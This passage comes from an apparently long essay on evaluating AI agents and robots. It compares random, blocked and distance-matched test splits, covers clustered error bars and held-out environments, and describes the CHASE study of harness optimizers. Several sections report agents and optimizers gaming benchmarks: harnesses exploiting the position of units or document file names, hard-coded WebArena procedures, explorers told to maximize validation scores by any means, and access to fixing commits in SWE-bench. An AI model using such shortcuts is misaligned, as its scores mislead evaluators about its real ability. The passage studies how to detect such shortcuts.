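These results don't contradict the landscape simulations that favoured blocking, because those simulations measured the true error on new landscapes, while Wadoux and colleagues measured it on the landscape that supplied the training cells. They anticipate the objection that blocking validates the modelling method rather than a particular map, and they answer that nobody has explained what validating a method means. But for agents the distinction is fairly clear. A developer may want to know how well an agent works on the 20 websites its customers use, or how well it will work on websites that nobody has listed yet. Agent data usually consist of many episodes from few environments, like the clustered samples in the Amazon, so a random split over episodes is likely to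 overestimate performance on the unlisted websites.

### Game levels from a single generator

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers have defined a target population exactly. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, noted that the most common benchmarks used the same environments for training and testing. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level from a number called a seed. The target population is every level the program can generate from about four billion seeds, so drawing seeds at random gives a probability sample of it.

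The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps. The researchers then measured average performance over 10,000 episodes on training levels and 10,000 on test levels, and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. Since both sets of levels came from the same generator, the gap between the two scores measured overfitting to the particular training levels. The gap was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000. The agent with the unlimited supply, which saw about two million different levels, did best on the test levels.

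Procgen extended the design to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that the agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test performance. For routine use, they recommended training on 500 levels of a game, because agents begin to generalize near that number, and testing on the game's full distribution of levels.

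They also tried training on a fixed sequence of levels, which approximates how the older benchmarks worked. An agent started each episode at the first level and moved to the next whenever it finished one, so it rarely got past the twentieth. Agents became competent at the early levels in most games. But when the researchers shuffled the levels at test time, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

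Advocates of blocking would accept this design. With billions of seeds, a randomly drawn test level is almost certain to be new to the agent, so a random sample of levels is also a set of held-out environments. Advocates of random sampling and of blocking disagree only when someone samples episodes although the population of interest is environments, or when a blocked split deliberately excludes test environments that resemble the training ones.

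A random sample also can't show whether an agent relies on a feature that the whole population shares. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that had learned only to run right could score as well as one that was looking for the coin.

### Shared repositories and reused benchmarks

Real software has no generator with numbered seeds, so developers of coding agents have to judge which relationships between training and test data matter. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MINDFORGE* that a repository can appear in both training and test data without causing leakage. They trained a 27-billion-parameter language model on records of a stronger model rebuilding command-line programs from scratch. The stronger model could run each program and read its documentation but never saw its source code. After training, the 27-billion-parameter model improved on seven other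 software benchmarks.

Chen, Chang and colleagues compared the 562 repositories behind the training data with those behind the seven benchmarks and found five in common, covering 17 test tasks. Three of the tasks belong to DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, and the model failed all three before and after training. The other 14 belong to SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of reported bugs and requests in several programming languages. The model solved 11 of these before training and 12 after. They conclude that the overlap doesn't imply leakage of tasks or solutions. The training tasks required writing a program without its source code, whereas the test tasks require changing existing source code, and the versions of the code differ. The training data also contained none of the benchmarks' prompts, tests or reference solutions.

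The overlap is too small to have affected the headline result much. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks, so one extra success adds a third of a percentage point, and the model gained 5.2 points. The general claim has less support, because the 14 tasks come from only two repositories and a difference of one task can't distinguish a small benefit from none. The audit also covers only the added training, so it can't show whether the original model had memorized a repository. A simple comparison of names would have missed one of the five shared repositories, because the training list used its former name.

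Benchmarks can also leak information through repeated use. A researcher who tries a hundred models and keeps the one with the best score may have selected for peculiarities of the test items. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied this in language-model agents that do machine-learning research. An "explorer" agent made up to several hundred attempts at changing a training program and received a score on a validation set after each one. The validation scores stayed close throughout to scores on a separate holdout set that the agent never used. This was true on all eight datasets, which ranged from census tables to image generation.

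Their explanation is that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. To test it, they had another agent compress each strategy into at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent received this note and the training data but had no access to the validation set. It scored within 5% of the explorer, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points where the explorer had set a new best score. A 32-token note can't hold many details about individual validation items, so the improvements must have come mostly from the strategy.

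In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best. It did as well as or slightly better than explorers that saw full scores, on all eight datasets. This restriction also gives a mathematical guarantee. If the feedback can take only M different forms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between validation error and true error is at most

√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

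where n is the number of validation items. Fifty attempts can place the seventh improvement in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation items and a 5% allowance for error shared among seven improvements, the bound is 4.7 percentage points at the seventh and 2.4 at the first. On the five classification datasets, a sharper version gave bounds of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the gaps between validation and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

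Bertran and colleagues checked that the compression test could fail. They gave explorers direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Fresh agents with 128-token notes failed to reproduce the performance at every one of those 38 checkpoints. They failed at only 6 of the other 64.

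The study is good evidence that ordinary reuse of a benchmark does less damage than the worst-case theory allows. But it assumes independent items drawn from one distribution, and its holdout sets came from the same datasets as the training data. If a model relied on a feature shared across a whole dataset, its holdout score would rise along with its validation score. The study therefore tests for overfitting through repeated selection, but not whether the models work on data from other sources.

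### Counting clusters instead of items

On the random-sampling view, correlation between tasks matters when it comes from how people draw the sample. A sample of 500 tasks drawn independently from a list of all tasks has no such correlation, even if some of the tasks come from the same repository. Most benchmark builders instead choose some repositories and take many tasks from each. This is cluster sampling, where a cluster is a group of items that enter the sample together, and it gives less information than drawing the same number of tasks independently.

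Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard correction to language-model evaluation. The standard error is the typical amount by which a score would vary between samples of the same design. Let sᵢ be the score on item i, s̄ the average over n items, and SE₀ the usual standard error, which treats the items as independent. The clustered standard error comes from

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

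where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If items in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller applied the formula to real results from Anthropic's models on three question sets. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each math problem in ten languages. The last column shows the effective sample size, calculated from the ratio of the two standard errors. This is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

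| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a much less precise score.

When all clusters are the same size, the correction reduces to one factor. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, obtains the sum by assuming that every pair of items in a cluster has the same covariance. Let each cluster have m items, let v be the variance of a single score, and let ρ be the intraclass correlation, so that each pair has covariance ρv. There are n/m clusters with m(m − 1) ordered pairs each, or n(m − 1) pairs in all. The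 variance of the average is therefore

v/n + n(m − 1)ρv/n² = (v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the bracket the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size.

A hypothetical coding benchmark has 500 tasks, 50 from each of ten repositories, and an agent solves 60% of them. If the tasks were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points. With an intraclass correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 500 tasks give about as much information as 85 independent ones, and the standard error is 5.3 points. The 95% confidence interval widens from about ±4 points to ±10, which is larger than many of the differences between agents on leaderboards.

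Adding tasks from the same ten repositories hardly helps. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, which is 100 here, so even a million tasks would be equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones. Taking 500 tasks from 100 repositories, five from each, would raise the effective sample size to about 357 and cut the standard error to 2.6 points.

The right standard error, like the score itself, depends on the target population. If a company wants to know how an agent performs on its own ten repositories, those ten are the whole population of repositories, not a sample. The correction for sampling repositories then doesn't apply, and the standard error is at most about 2.2 points. The standard error of 5.3 points applies to a claim about coding in general, for which the ten repositories are a sample.

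Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation to measure how consistent an agent is across attempts. Consistency is desirable, but it makes repeated attempts less informative about other tasks. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office-work agents in simulated workspaces, found a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. At that level, repeating one task any number of times gives no more information than attempting about two independent tasks. The benchmark therefore uses a cluster bootstrap. It averages the attempts at each task, then resamples the tasks with replacement 10,000 times to measure how much the overall mean varies.

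Other agent benchmarks apply the correction only in part or not at all. According to *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark of agents that extract knowledge about fruit-fly genes, the papers that introduced SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld gave scores without formal confidence intervals. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) notes that 200 of its coding runs come from 73 tasks, which makes the effective sample smaller than 200, but doesn't adjust its figures. *DSABench* (2026) resamples whole tasks but warns that its intervals still miss some of the correlation between tasks that share databases. When clusters are nested like this, an evaluator who wants to make claims about new databases should resample databases.

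Clustering usually does less harm when two agents attempt the same tasks. If a repository is difficult for both, its difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. Miller gives a version of the formula for such paired differences. But if only one agent trained on a repository, its advantage there doesn't cancel. That advantage varies between repositories, so the precision of the comparison again depends on how many repositories there are.

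### Intervals from a handful of clusters

The usual confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve. In a clustered benchmark, the independent quantities are the clusters, so there must be many of them, and ten repositories may be too few. The clustered formula also underestimates the variance because it measures deviations from the benchmark's own average, which the same few clusters determine. With k clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average about (k − 1)/k of the true variance. For ten clusters, this makes the standard error only about 5% too low, but with a single cluster the deviations cancel and the formula gives almost zero. With few clusters, the estimate is also noisy, so a benchmark can seem precise because its repositories happened to give similar scores.

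Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. On small clustered benchmarks, intervals from the clustered formula and the bootstrap also contained the true rate less often than their nominal level.

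The only method they tried with the right coverage at every size was a Bayesian one. It assumes that each cluster t has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate θ, and that a parameter d controls how tightly the cluster rates gather around θ. If the agent solves Yₜ of the Nₜ tasks in cluster t, then Yₜ follows a beta-binomial distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). To calculate an interval, the analyst

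1. draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from prior distributions, which describe what values are plausible before seeing the results;
2. weights each pair by the probability it gives to the observed counts in all the clusters;
3. resamples the values of θ according to those weights and takes the middle 95%.

The interval remains sensible when an agent solves every task or none, whereas the usual formula then gives an interval of zero width.

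The simulation somewhat favours this method because Bowyer and colleagues generated the clustered benchmarks from the same priors that the method assumes, which gives Bayesian intervals the right average coverage by construction. In further tests they varied the distribution of θ and coverage stayed nearly correct, but they still drew d from the assumed prior. The intraclass correlation in this model is 1/(1 + d), and the probability of a correlation below 0.1 is about one in 8,000 under their prior. For the ten-repository benchmark above, an analyst should use a prior that gives larger values of d more probability. Otherwise the method will assume from the start that tasks in a repository are far more alike than they are.

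Mixed models, which Mandujano Reyes recommends for comparing several agents, need similar care. When the clustering is weak, fitting software sometimes estimates the variance between clusters as zero and then treats the items as independent without warning. Ten repositories provide little information about repositories in general, whatever the method, but the Bayesian interval at least represents that uncertainty.

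### Where a random sample of agent tasks would come from

A strong objection to this view is that almost no agent benchmark is a probability sample. To draw one, an evaluator needs a list of the population, or a procedure that gives every member a known chance of selection. No such list exists for the websites an agent might visit or the jobs a user might give it. Benchmark builders use what they can find, so their benchmarks are convenience samples.

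Chen, Chang and colleagues selected heavily when they built their training environments. They began with 2,235 repositories from curated lists of command-line programs. A screening agent rejected any that needed the internet, passwords or special hardware, or whose behaviour was hard to identify, leaving 1,206. Another agent built and packaged 1,002 of these, and 562 ended up in the training data. This is a reasonable way to collect training environments, and builders of test environments face similar practical limits. But programs that were obscure, awkward to build or dependent on other services had little or no chance of selection, and weighting the sample cannot make up for programs that had no chance.

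Miller's error bars don't solve this problem, because the formula assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a larger, unseen population. When that is true, a clustered standard error estimates how much the score would vary between samples. But if the benchmark's builders favored popular, well-documented repositories, the score could be ten points too high for software in general, and the error bars wouldn't account for that bias.

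Wadoux and colleagues accept that probability sampling is sometimes impractical. Heuvelink, one of the four, said the same in a lecture reported by the soil-data institute ISRIC, citing cost as one reason. Wadoux and colleagues think random cross-validation may often come close to the true accuracy when there is no such sample, but that nobody can verify this in practice. Their own experiment shows that it is too optimistic when the data are clustered, as most agent data appear to be. Nowosad, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report a consensus that an independent probability sample is the ideal way to assess a map, but find no agreement on what to do when there isn't one, which is common.

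Agent developers do have one source of true random samples, the logs of their deployed agents. A company that keeps complete logs can draw sessions at random, have people grade them, and get an unbiased estimate of performance over the period the logs cover, without needing blocks or buffers. Ecologists can seldom sample so cheaply. But the estimate applies only to tasks users gave the agent during that period, and developers need most of their evaluations before release, when there are no logs.

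## The case for matching the split to the intended use

Before release, a developer has no graded sample of real use but often knows something about the cases the system will handle. In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer argue that this knowledge should determine the split, so that test cases differ from the training data about as much as the cases in use will. A random split of clustered data makes the test too easy, while holding out large blocks of a well-sampled area makes it too hard. They offer this approach as a proxy for a probability sample, not a replacement for one.

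Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer describe interpolation and extrapolation as the ends of a continuum, although researchers usually treat them as separate situations. Their reason is that an area can lie inside the outer boundary of the training points and still contain large gaps where prediction is about as hard as in a new region. On this view, test cases should be about as far from the training data as the cases the model will be used on, and independence between training and test data is not a goal in itself. Wadoux and colleagues' complaint that blocking creates extrapolation therefore applies only when the test requires more extrapolation than use will. This argument covers models built for prediction, and models built to explain something may need a harder test.

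### Matching distances step by step

Milà, Meyer and colleagues proposed the first version of the method in 2022. It tested on one observation at a time, which is slow for large datasets. In 2024, Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, in *kNNDM CV*, replaced it with k-fold nearest neighbour distance matching. For 4,000 strongly clustered training points, this cut the time for assigning folds and training models from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes. The method works as follows:

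1. For each case the model will have to predict, compute the distance to the nearest training case.
2. For each training case, compute the distance to the nearest other training case. If a statistical test doesn't show that these distances tend to be shorter than those in step 1, use random folds.
3. Otherwise, group the training cases into q clusters, trying up to 100 values of q between the number of folds and the number of training cases.
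4. For each q, deal the clusters out so that neighbouring clusters go into different folds, and compute the distance from each training case to the nearest one outside its fold.
5. Keep the folds whose distances best match those in step 1.

The measure of the match is the Wasserstein distance. Let G(r) be the share of cases in use that have a training case within distance r, and let G*(r) be the same share for the test cases in cross-validation. Then

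W = ∫ |G*(r) − G(r)| dr

which is the area between the two curves. If both lists of distances are equally long, W is the average gap between them after sorting each from shortest to longest.

Suppose a developer can place websites on a line according to how much they differ. An agent has trained on eight sites, at positions 0, 1, 3, 4, 10, 11, 13 and 14, and customers will use it on four others, at 6, 7, 8 and 18. The distances from those four to the nearest training site are 2, 3, 2 and 4, or 2.75 on average. Suppose also that the agent fails 10% of tasks on a site just like one in training, and 5 percentage points more for each unit of distance. Its true failure rate in use is then 23.75%. With two folds, three values of q give these estimates:

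| Clusters | First fold | Second fold | Distances in the test | W | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 3, 10, 13 | 1, 4, 11, 14 | all 1 | 1.75 | 15% |
| 4 | 0, 1, 10, 11 | 3, 4, 13, 14 | 2 or 3 | 0.25 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 10, 11, 13, 14 | 6 to 10 | 5.25 | 50% |

The method would select four clusters. Splitting near-twins between train and test makes the agent look too reliable, while holding out half the line at a time more than doubles its apparent failure rate. In this example, each estimate is off by exactly 5 points times the mismatch W. More generally, if the agent's expected error depends only on distance and changes by at most c per unit, a mismatch of W can bias the estimate by at most cW.

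Linnenbrink and colleagues also found, in simulations on the Iberian Peninsula, that estimates were generally closer to the truth when W was smaller. They trained 500 random forests on samples of 100 points, in arrangements from strongly regular to strongly clustered. Matched folds gave reasonably reliable estimates for every arrangement, whereas random folds failed on clustered data and spatial folds usually overestimated the error. They also advise pooling the test predictions before computing the error, which avoids the averaging problem that may have affected Mahoney and colleagues' results for buffered leave-one-out.

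### Results across the continuum

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer extended Wadoux and colleagues' Amazon simulation to test the method across the whole continuum. They compared random folds, spatial blocks and matched folds under four ways of sampling the training data, repeating each 100 times.

The first three designs were a random sample of the whole area, a sample that left out parts of it, and a clustered sample. Random folds suited the random sample, but in the other two designs they tested the model too close to its training data. Blocks tested it too far away in all three. Matched folds gave reliable error estimates in all three.

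The fourth design put all the training points in one region and had the model predict another. Matched folds and blocks came much closer than random folds to the distances in use, but both still underestimated the error. The new region contained conditions unlike any in the training data, so no split of that data could test the model on them.

### The area where an estimate holds

Because of this failure, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer want developers to report where an estimate applies. They use the area of applicability, which Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define as the area where the cross-validation error holds on average. To find it, an analyst

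1. standardizes each predictor and multiplies it by its importance in the model, so that differences the model ignores count for little;
2. measures the distance from each new case to the nearest training case and divides it by the average distance between training cases, which gives a dissimilarity index;
3. computes the same index for each training case, using the nearest training case in a different fold;
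4. excludes every new case whose index is above the 95th percentile of the training cases' values.

If the nearest training case is 2.46 units away and training cases are on average 2.29 units apart, the index is 1.07.

Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile after trying six cutoffs on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe. With this cutoff, the true error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average, while the true error outside it was considerably higher. According to *waywiser* (2023), a software package for assessing spatial models, Meyer and Pebesma's 2021 version sets the cutoff at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. A model's own uncertainty estimates are a poor substitute for the index. Meyer and Pebesma show that a random forest's prediction intervals can stay just as wide outside the range of its training data, even though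 its predictions become unreliable there.

Since the cutoff comes from the folds, the choice of split changes the area of applicability as well as the score. For the eight websites, a simple cutoff is the largest distance in the test. The split that separates near-twins estimates a 15% failure rate, but its cutoff of 1 excludes all four of the customers' sites. The matched split has a cutoff of 3, which includes three of those sites and excludes the one at position 18. The true failure rate on the three is 21.7%, close to the matched split's estimate of 22.5%. In the Amazon simulation, estimates also agreed better with the true error when the researchers counted only predictions inside the area of applicability. A high score from a random split can therefore be accurate for a small set of cases near the training data.

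### Weighting the test cases

Matching distances is not enough when difficulty also depends on something other than distance. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) simulated landscapes in which noise increased from west to east. Matched folds removed the bias in the error estimate when the training points were clustered, but the bias remained when more of the points came from one end of the landscape. In that case, the folds reproduced the distances without reproducing the mix of low-noise and high-noise areas.

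Their alternative is to leave the test cases as they are and weight the results. They describe each case by its conditions x and its distance d from the training data. If p_use(x, d) is how common such cases are in use and p_test(x, d) how common they are in the test, the ideal weight is

w(x, d) = p_use(x, d) / p_test(x, d)

and the weighted average of the test errors estimates the average error in use. This ratio is hard to estimate when x has many components. Brenning and Suesse therefore divide each component and the distance into a few classes, then choose weights that make the share of test cases in every class equal its share in use. They create the test cases with buffers of many different widths, so that the test includes both short and long distances. Of the methods they compared, only this one and a version that estimates the ratio directly, both with buffered test cases, stayed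 nearly unbiased under every sampling design.

Suppose 80 of 100 test episodes take place on complicated websites, where an agent fails 40% of the time, and 20 on simple ones, where it fails 10%. The unweighted failure rate is 34%. If only 20% of real use involves complicated sites, those episodes get a weight of 0.25 and the others a weight of 4, and the failure rate falls to 16%. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 100 episodes have an effective sample size of about 31, even if they are independent.

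Brenning and Suesse mapped nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is harder to predict. Weighting gave error estimates about 15–35% lower than the other methods did. Even random folds had apparently overestimated the error, because the stations were concentrated in difficult places. The true error across Germany is unknown, so the main evidence for the lower estimate is how the method performed in simulations. The weights also reduced the effective sample size to 63.

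### Holdouts for agents of different generality

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue for a similar principle for language-model agents in *AI Agents That Matter*, without measuring distances. They argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out data should differ from the training data. Failure in other programming languages counts against a coding agent only if the developer means it to work in them. They sorted 17 benchmarks by the generality each appeared to claim and checked whether each held out the kind of data that level of generality requires.

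| Claimed generality | What the test should withhold | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed distribution of tasks | New samples from the same distribution | 1 of 1 |
| One kind of task, under changing conditions | Samples from a different distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in a domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

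Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, even counting those that only planned to create one. Seven had no holdout and no announced plan for one. Mind2Web, a set of web tasks that holds out two broad categories of website, was the only benchmark for a whole domain that had a suitable holdout. ALFWorld, which tests agents on household tasks, holds out rooms and task instances but uses the same six task types in training and test. Many benchmarks didn't state how general they were meant to be, so Kapoor and colleagues had to guess, and a different guess could change the count. The survey describes benchmarks as of mid-2024, and some later datasets do state their intended level of generality. AgentDrift, for example, limits its claim to new trajectories.

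An agent called STeP shows the risk of evaluating without a suitable holdout. In 2024 it led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, by solving 35.8% of the tasks, more than double the best baseline in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written procedures for the benchmark's specific tasks. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for instance, the agent added a fixed ending to the current web address. That is a reasonable way to automate known tasks, but it would stop working if the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues expected such an agent to do far worse on new websites, but didn't test this.

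The four levels form a coarse scale of distance. A developer only has to identify what will be new in use and withhold it from training, without calculating how far apart two websites are. However, a developer can withhold the right kind of thing and still end up with a test that is much easier or harder than real use.

### CALVIN's held-out room

Robotics researchers apply the same rule to physical settings. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), advises that a split should hold out the factor the claim is about. It notes that random splits of episodes may leave the same objects, scenes and instructions in both the training and test sets, whereas CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, can hold out an entire environment.

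*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) has four simulated environments, A to D, in which a robot arm at a desk follows instructions such as "open the drawer". All four support the same 34 tasks. They differ in their textures and in the positions of the drawer, sliding door, button and switch, but the desk, robot and fixed camera stay in the same place. Researchers can train and test in D alone, train in all four and test in D, or train in A, B and C and test in D. Only the last option holds D out of training. The test instructions use new wording in all three.

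With the fixed camera and another on the gripper, the original baseline completed 51.8% of single tasks in D when trained only there, 49.7% when trained in all four environments, and 38.0% when trained without D. With two other sensor combinations, it also did better when trained in all four environments than when D was held out. With the fixed camera alone, it scored slightly higher without D, 38.6% against 35.6%, but with 340 attempts each, that difference could be due to chance. The baseline almost never completed the main test, which requires five tasks in a row. The system in *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026), fine-tuned on A, B and C, has since completed all five tasks in D in 62.3% of 1,000 sequences, and averaged 4.02 tasks in a row.

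The splits are easy to confuse when comparing results. *EquiVLA* (2026) reports an average of 4.03 tasks in D and calls D "held-out", although its training data include D. *EquiVLA*'s score is almost the same as the one in *Action Intent as a Bridge*, but it doesn't measure performance in an unseen environment. *RoboSeed* (2026) uses the same split as *EquiVLA* but states that it doesn't test transfer to a held-out environment.

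Even when used correctly, the split supports only a limited claim. *VLM4VLA* (2026), which trains on A, B and C to keep models from overfitting to familiar colours, describes the environments as differing mainly in colour. Every type of fixture in D also occurs in training. A high score is therefore evidence that the robot can cope with a recoloured and rearranged version of a familiar desk, but it is little evidence that it can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. Because all 1,000 sequences take place in D, the score also measures performance in only one new environment.

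### When the use or the distance is unknown

Matching and weighting both require a description of the intended use. This is easier to get than a probability sample, because a developer needs to know what the cases look like but doesn't have to grade the agent on them. Ungraded requests from a pilot or an earlier version could be enough. But users of a general-purpose agent may give it new kinds of tasks as soon as it can do them. Brenning and Suesse acknowledge that their assumption is hard to meet when conditions keep changing or when the important events are rare and extreme. A developer who controls the description also has an incentive to make the intended use look familiar, which would justify an easier test.

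Choosing a distance measure is harder, because two websites may look alike but require different actions. A developer can check a proposed measure by plotting the agent's failure rate against it. If failures don't become more common with distance, matching that distance won't make the estimate more accurate, and some other difference may explain why the agent fails. This check requires failures at many distances, which a benchmark with four environments can't provide.

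For agents built on large pretrained models, it may be impossible to compute the distance to the nearest training case, because the training data include the pretraining corpus, which outside evaluators usually can't search. Gao and colleagues note that even an "unseen cup" may resemble examples from pretraining, and they ask researchers to report what the training data cover for each factor in the claim. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a website absent from the fine-tuning data is also new to the model.

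A developer who can't describe the intended use can report several scores instead of one. Ploton and colleagues did this when they plotted accuracy against the width of the buffer. VIMA-Bench, a robot benchmark described by Gao and colleagues, has four levels of difficulty: new placements of objects, new combinations, new objects and textures, and new tasks. Someone choosing an agent can look at the score for the level closest to their intended use. These levels don't require a numerical measure of distance, but they cover only the kinds of novelty that the benchmark's designers thought to vary.

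## The case for changing the test's conventions as well as its tasks

Random sampling, blocking and matching don't change features that every available case shares, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun. Benchmarks for language-model agents have similar conventions, such as a standard file layout, order of search results or format for tool output. These conventions stay the same when an evaluator holds out tasks or whole repositories. Some researchers therefore want a test of generalization to change the conventions as well as the tasks.

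In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in detail for changing a test's conventions as well as its tasks. They study harness optimization, in which a coding agent, the Proposer, repeatedly rewrites the harness around a fixed language model to raise the benchmark score. The Proposer can read the scores and full records of earlier runs, which may reveal how the benchmark arranges its tasks as well as how to solve them.

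### Shortcuts that held-out tasks can't expose

Zhu and colleagues call a shortcut task-specific if it works only on particular tasks. For example, a harness could recognize one question's ID and open the document that contains the answer. This raises the score on the tasks the Proposer worked with but not on new ones, so an ordinary held-out test exposes it. A benchmark-wide shortcut uses a regularity in how the benchmark presents all its tasks, so it raises the score on held-out tasks too.

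The main example is OfficeQA, a benchmark of 246 questions about 697 U.S. Treasury documents. More than half of the questions mention a scale such as thousands or millions, and 95.2% of the unit statements in the documents come directly before a table. A harness could include an instruction to look for units just above each table. This instruction would work equally well on held-out questions, but it could fail on documents that put the units elsewhere.

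Optimizers can also overfit to particular tasks. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, an optimizer named Meta-Harness chose the best of nine candidate harnesses by their scores on 30 questions. The chosen harness beat the initial one on those questions, 84.4% to 81.1%, but scored 9.8 points below it on 45 new questions. Bertran and colleagues' reassuring results on the reuse of validation data evidently don't extend to selection on so few items. New questions exposed this overfitting, but they wouldn't expose a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark.

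Zhu and colleagues don't count it as a shortcut when a harness uses something that solving the task requires. On a multiple-choice test, a harness can learn to write its answer in the form the scorer reads, but it takes a shortcut if it prefers option C because correct answers often appear there. A coding agent can learn a repository's test framework, but it shouldn't read the later commit that contains the fix, though some versions of SWE-bench Verified allowed this.

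To measure reliance on conventions, they compare gains. Let G_rel be the optimized harness's score minus the initial harness's score on the benchmark as released. Let G₀ be the same difference on a neutralized version, in which the conventions no longer help. Then

G_rel = G₀ + Δ

where G₀ is the part of the gain that survives neutralization and Δ is the part that doesn't. Subtracting the initial harness's score cancels any drop that both harnesses suffer equally. Suppose a harness gains 10 points on the Proposer's tasks and 10 on held-out tasks, but only 2 on the neutralized version. The held-out test finds no overfitting, although 8 of the 10 points depend on the conventions.

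### A search for conventions that matter

Nobody can build the neutralized version of a real benchmark without knowing all its shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a second coding agent, the Challenger, to look for changes that make the new harness lose its gain. They call the whole procedure CHASE, for Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution. On OfficeQA it runs as follows:

1. The Proposer writes three candidate harnesses, using results on 49 questions. The program rules out any harness that loses more than 5 points of gain under a change already in the archive, and keeps the highest scorer among the rest. The current and initial harnesses also compete.
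2. The Challenger proposes eight changes to how the benchmark presents its tasks.
3. Seven automatic checks screen each change. It must preserve the question and answer, the available information, the tools and limits, and the scoring. It must also alter only what the Challenger declared, apply the same rule to every question, and be reproducible and, where appropriate, reversible.
4. The program tries two of the remaining changes on another 49 questions and takes the more damaging one to 24 fresh questions. If the gain falls by at least 7.5 points there, the change enters the archive.
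5. After three rounds, the researchers freeze the harness and test it once on 76 sealed questions, both in the original format and under every archived change.

The sealed questions share no source documents with the questions used in the search, so this test combines a blocked split with a change of conventions.

In the first round, the new harness gained 8.2 points on the Proposer's questions. The Challenger suspected that the harness relied on the usual position of units and notes. The program then moved the text of each search result, without reordering it, into a differently named field of the tool's output, and the gain became a loss of 5.1 points. When the researchers also moved the units and notes, the harness's average score stayed the same. The harness was therefore sensitive to the output format, but the Challenger's explanation has no direct support.

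Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on Δ, assuming that some combination of the archived changes removes every shortcut. Even in the best case, the limit includes a sampling margin of

√( 8 ln(4k/α) / n )

where n is the number of sealed tasks, k is the number of versions in the archive, including the original, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − α/2. For the 76 OfficeQA questions, two versions and 95% probability, the margin is 68 percentage points, too wide to be useful. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 14,000 tasks, so the evidence for CHASE comes from its experiments.

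### How much of the gain survived

The clearest experiment uses Syn-Ledger, a synthetic benchmark of 320 arithmetic tasks that Zhu and colleagues built with known shortcuts. Each task comes with twelve documents, two of which contain the necessary figures. In the released version, those two tend to have short file names, sit in shallow folders and appear early in the search results, among other giveaways. In the neutralized version, these features don't indicate which documents matter. The table shows results on 208 sealed tasks, including results for HarnessEvolve, a rival optimizer.

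| Harness | Score, released | Score, neutralized | Gain, released | Gain, neutralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.89% | 15.22% | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% | 11.70 | 3.04 |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% | 5.29 | 23.08 |

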